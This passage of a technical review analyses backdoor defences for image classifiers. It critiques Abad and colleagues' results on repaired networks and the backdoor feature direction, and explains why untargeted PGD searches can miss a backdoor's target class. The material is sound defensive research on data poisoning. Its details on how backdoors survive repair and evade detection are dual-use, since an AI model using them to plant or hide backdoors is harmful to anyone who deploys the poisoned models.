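| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
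| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

A clean network scores about 10% on this measure, so both repairs had almost completely disabled the original triggers, except for BAN against Input-Aware. The new perturbations still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. The paper does not state which limit on perturbation size applies to these tests. It gives a maximum of 32/255 for its main experiments and a default of 8/255 in its appendix.

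Neither BAN nor NAD trains against L-infinity perturbations of the input, so the results can't show that such training fails. The NAD set-up was also unrealistic, because the teacher had trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset, and a defender with that much clean data could use the teacher itself.

The more important gap is the lack of a matching control. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the planted triggers, and concluded from the 10% success rate that these networks have no inherent backdoor region. That result shows that clean networks ignore the planted triggers, but not how they respond to a targeted search for a new perturbation, which the repaired networks faced.

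In a control experiment by Zhu and colleagues, adding one universal perturbation of at most 0.05 to triggered images made a clean CIFAR-10 network predict the target class 85.00% of the time. A search that tailors its perturbation to each image has more freedom, and a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125, would also allow larger changes. The networks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but success on 63% to 87% of images is no more than one would expect against an undefended network with no backdoor.

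Abad and colleagues also tried to repair networks by fine-tuning them on correctly labelled images with the new perturbations added. They then searched for perturbations again with a budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this search succeeded on 97.24% of images for BadNets, 99.04% for WaNet and 95.13% for the blended attack. For Input-Aware it succeeded on only 10.39%, but a budget of 32/255 raised that to 73.75%.

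This comes closer to L-infinity adversarial training but omits an essential step, computing new perturbations as the weights change. The researchers computed theirs on the poisoned network before the repair, so the network could learn to resist those perturbations and remain vulnerable to new ones. Mummadi and colleagues suspected the same weakness in defences that train on a fixed collection of perturbations.

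### What the backdoor direction adds

Abad and colleagues argue that their perturbations use the backdoor because they move the features in the same direction as the trigger. To find that direction, they average the network's features over clean images and over triggered ones, and take the difference:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2} .$$

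The direction $d$ was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor by moving the features of 100 clean images along it. Moving them 60% of the way to the triggered features raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%, and moving them the full distance raised it to close to 100%. The direction evidently captures what the trigger does to the network.

A perturbation along $d$ does not necessarily use the backdoor. These features feed directly into the final layer, which turns them into class scores. Abad and colleagues found that moving along $d$ mainly raises the target's score and has little effect on the others. Any perturbation that makes a network predict the target must raise the target's score relative to the rest, so it will probably align somewhat with such a direction whether or not there is a backdoor. Their search also explicitly rewards alignment,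 so we should expect to find it in the results.

Using the direction $d$ didn't make the search more successful either. Abad and colleagues compared the directed search with an ordinary targeted PGD search on ResNets before any repair, covering four backdoors on three datasets. At a budget of 32/255, the ordinary search did better in 11 of the 12 cases and equally well in the other. Its perturbations were somewhat less aligned with $d$, but Abad and colleagues describe the alignment as similar and conclude that both searches reach the same backdoor region. The alignment is equally consistent with $d$ being close to the direction that perturbations usually take to reach the target class. Measuring it on clean networks would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

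According to its abstract, the paper also proves that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers. The proof relies on assumptions about how networks compress images into features, and on the assumption that the trigger still works after small random changes. That last assumption already implies that slightly different triggers will work, but not that very different ones will.

### Untargeted search can miss the target class

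Abad and colleagues' most useful result for a defender comes from a simpler test, in which they ran untargeted PGD on poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, and counted which wrong answers it produced. The attacker's target was among the least common. On the WaNet network, the search ended in the target class only 1.03% of the time, whereas an even spread over the nine wrong classes would give about 11%. A targeted search with the same budget reached the target for 99.07% of images, so the untargeted search almost always missed a class that was within reach.

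This is a measured case of the cat-and-dog problem that motivated SAU. Ordinary adversarial training and I-BAU both use untargeted searches, so on a network like this one they would train on perturbations that lead mostly to classes unrelated to the backdoor. In principle, training could remove the easy wrong answers first, leaving the backdoor's target class as the worst remaining one. But a repair with a few hundred or a few thousand images may run out of time, or lose too much clean accuracy, before then.

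SAU may have failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet partly because its first search is the same as untargeted PGD. With 200 classes, that search can end on many classes other than the backdoor's target. Neural Cleanse, which succeeded there, tries every class. Nobody has tested this explanation, and an untargeted search doesn't always fail against WaNet, since SAU removed it on CIFAR-10.

Some untargeted searches also succeed, as Wang and colleagues' search on CLIP did for a faint trigger across the whole image. Whether a search succeeds depends on the loss it attacks as well as on the backdoor.

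If an untargeted search of a suspect model doesn't turn up a particular class, the defender can't treat that as evidence that the class is safe. Searching for every class in turn avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. Guessing a target for each image, as the neural polarizer does, reduces the problem with less computation.
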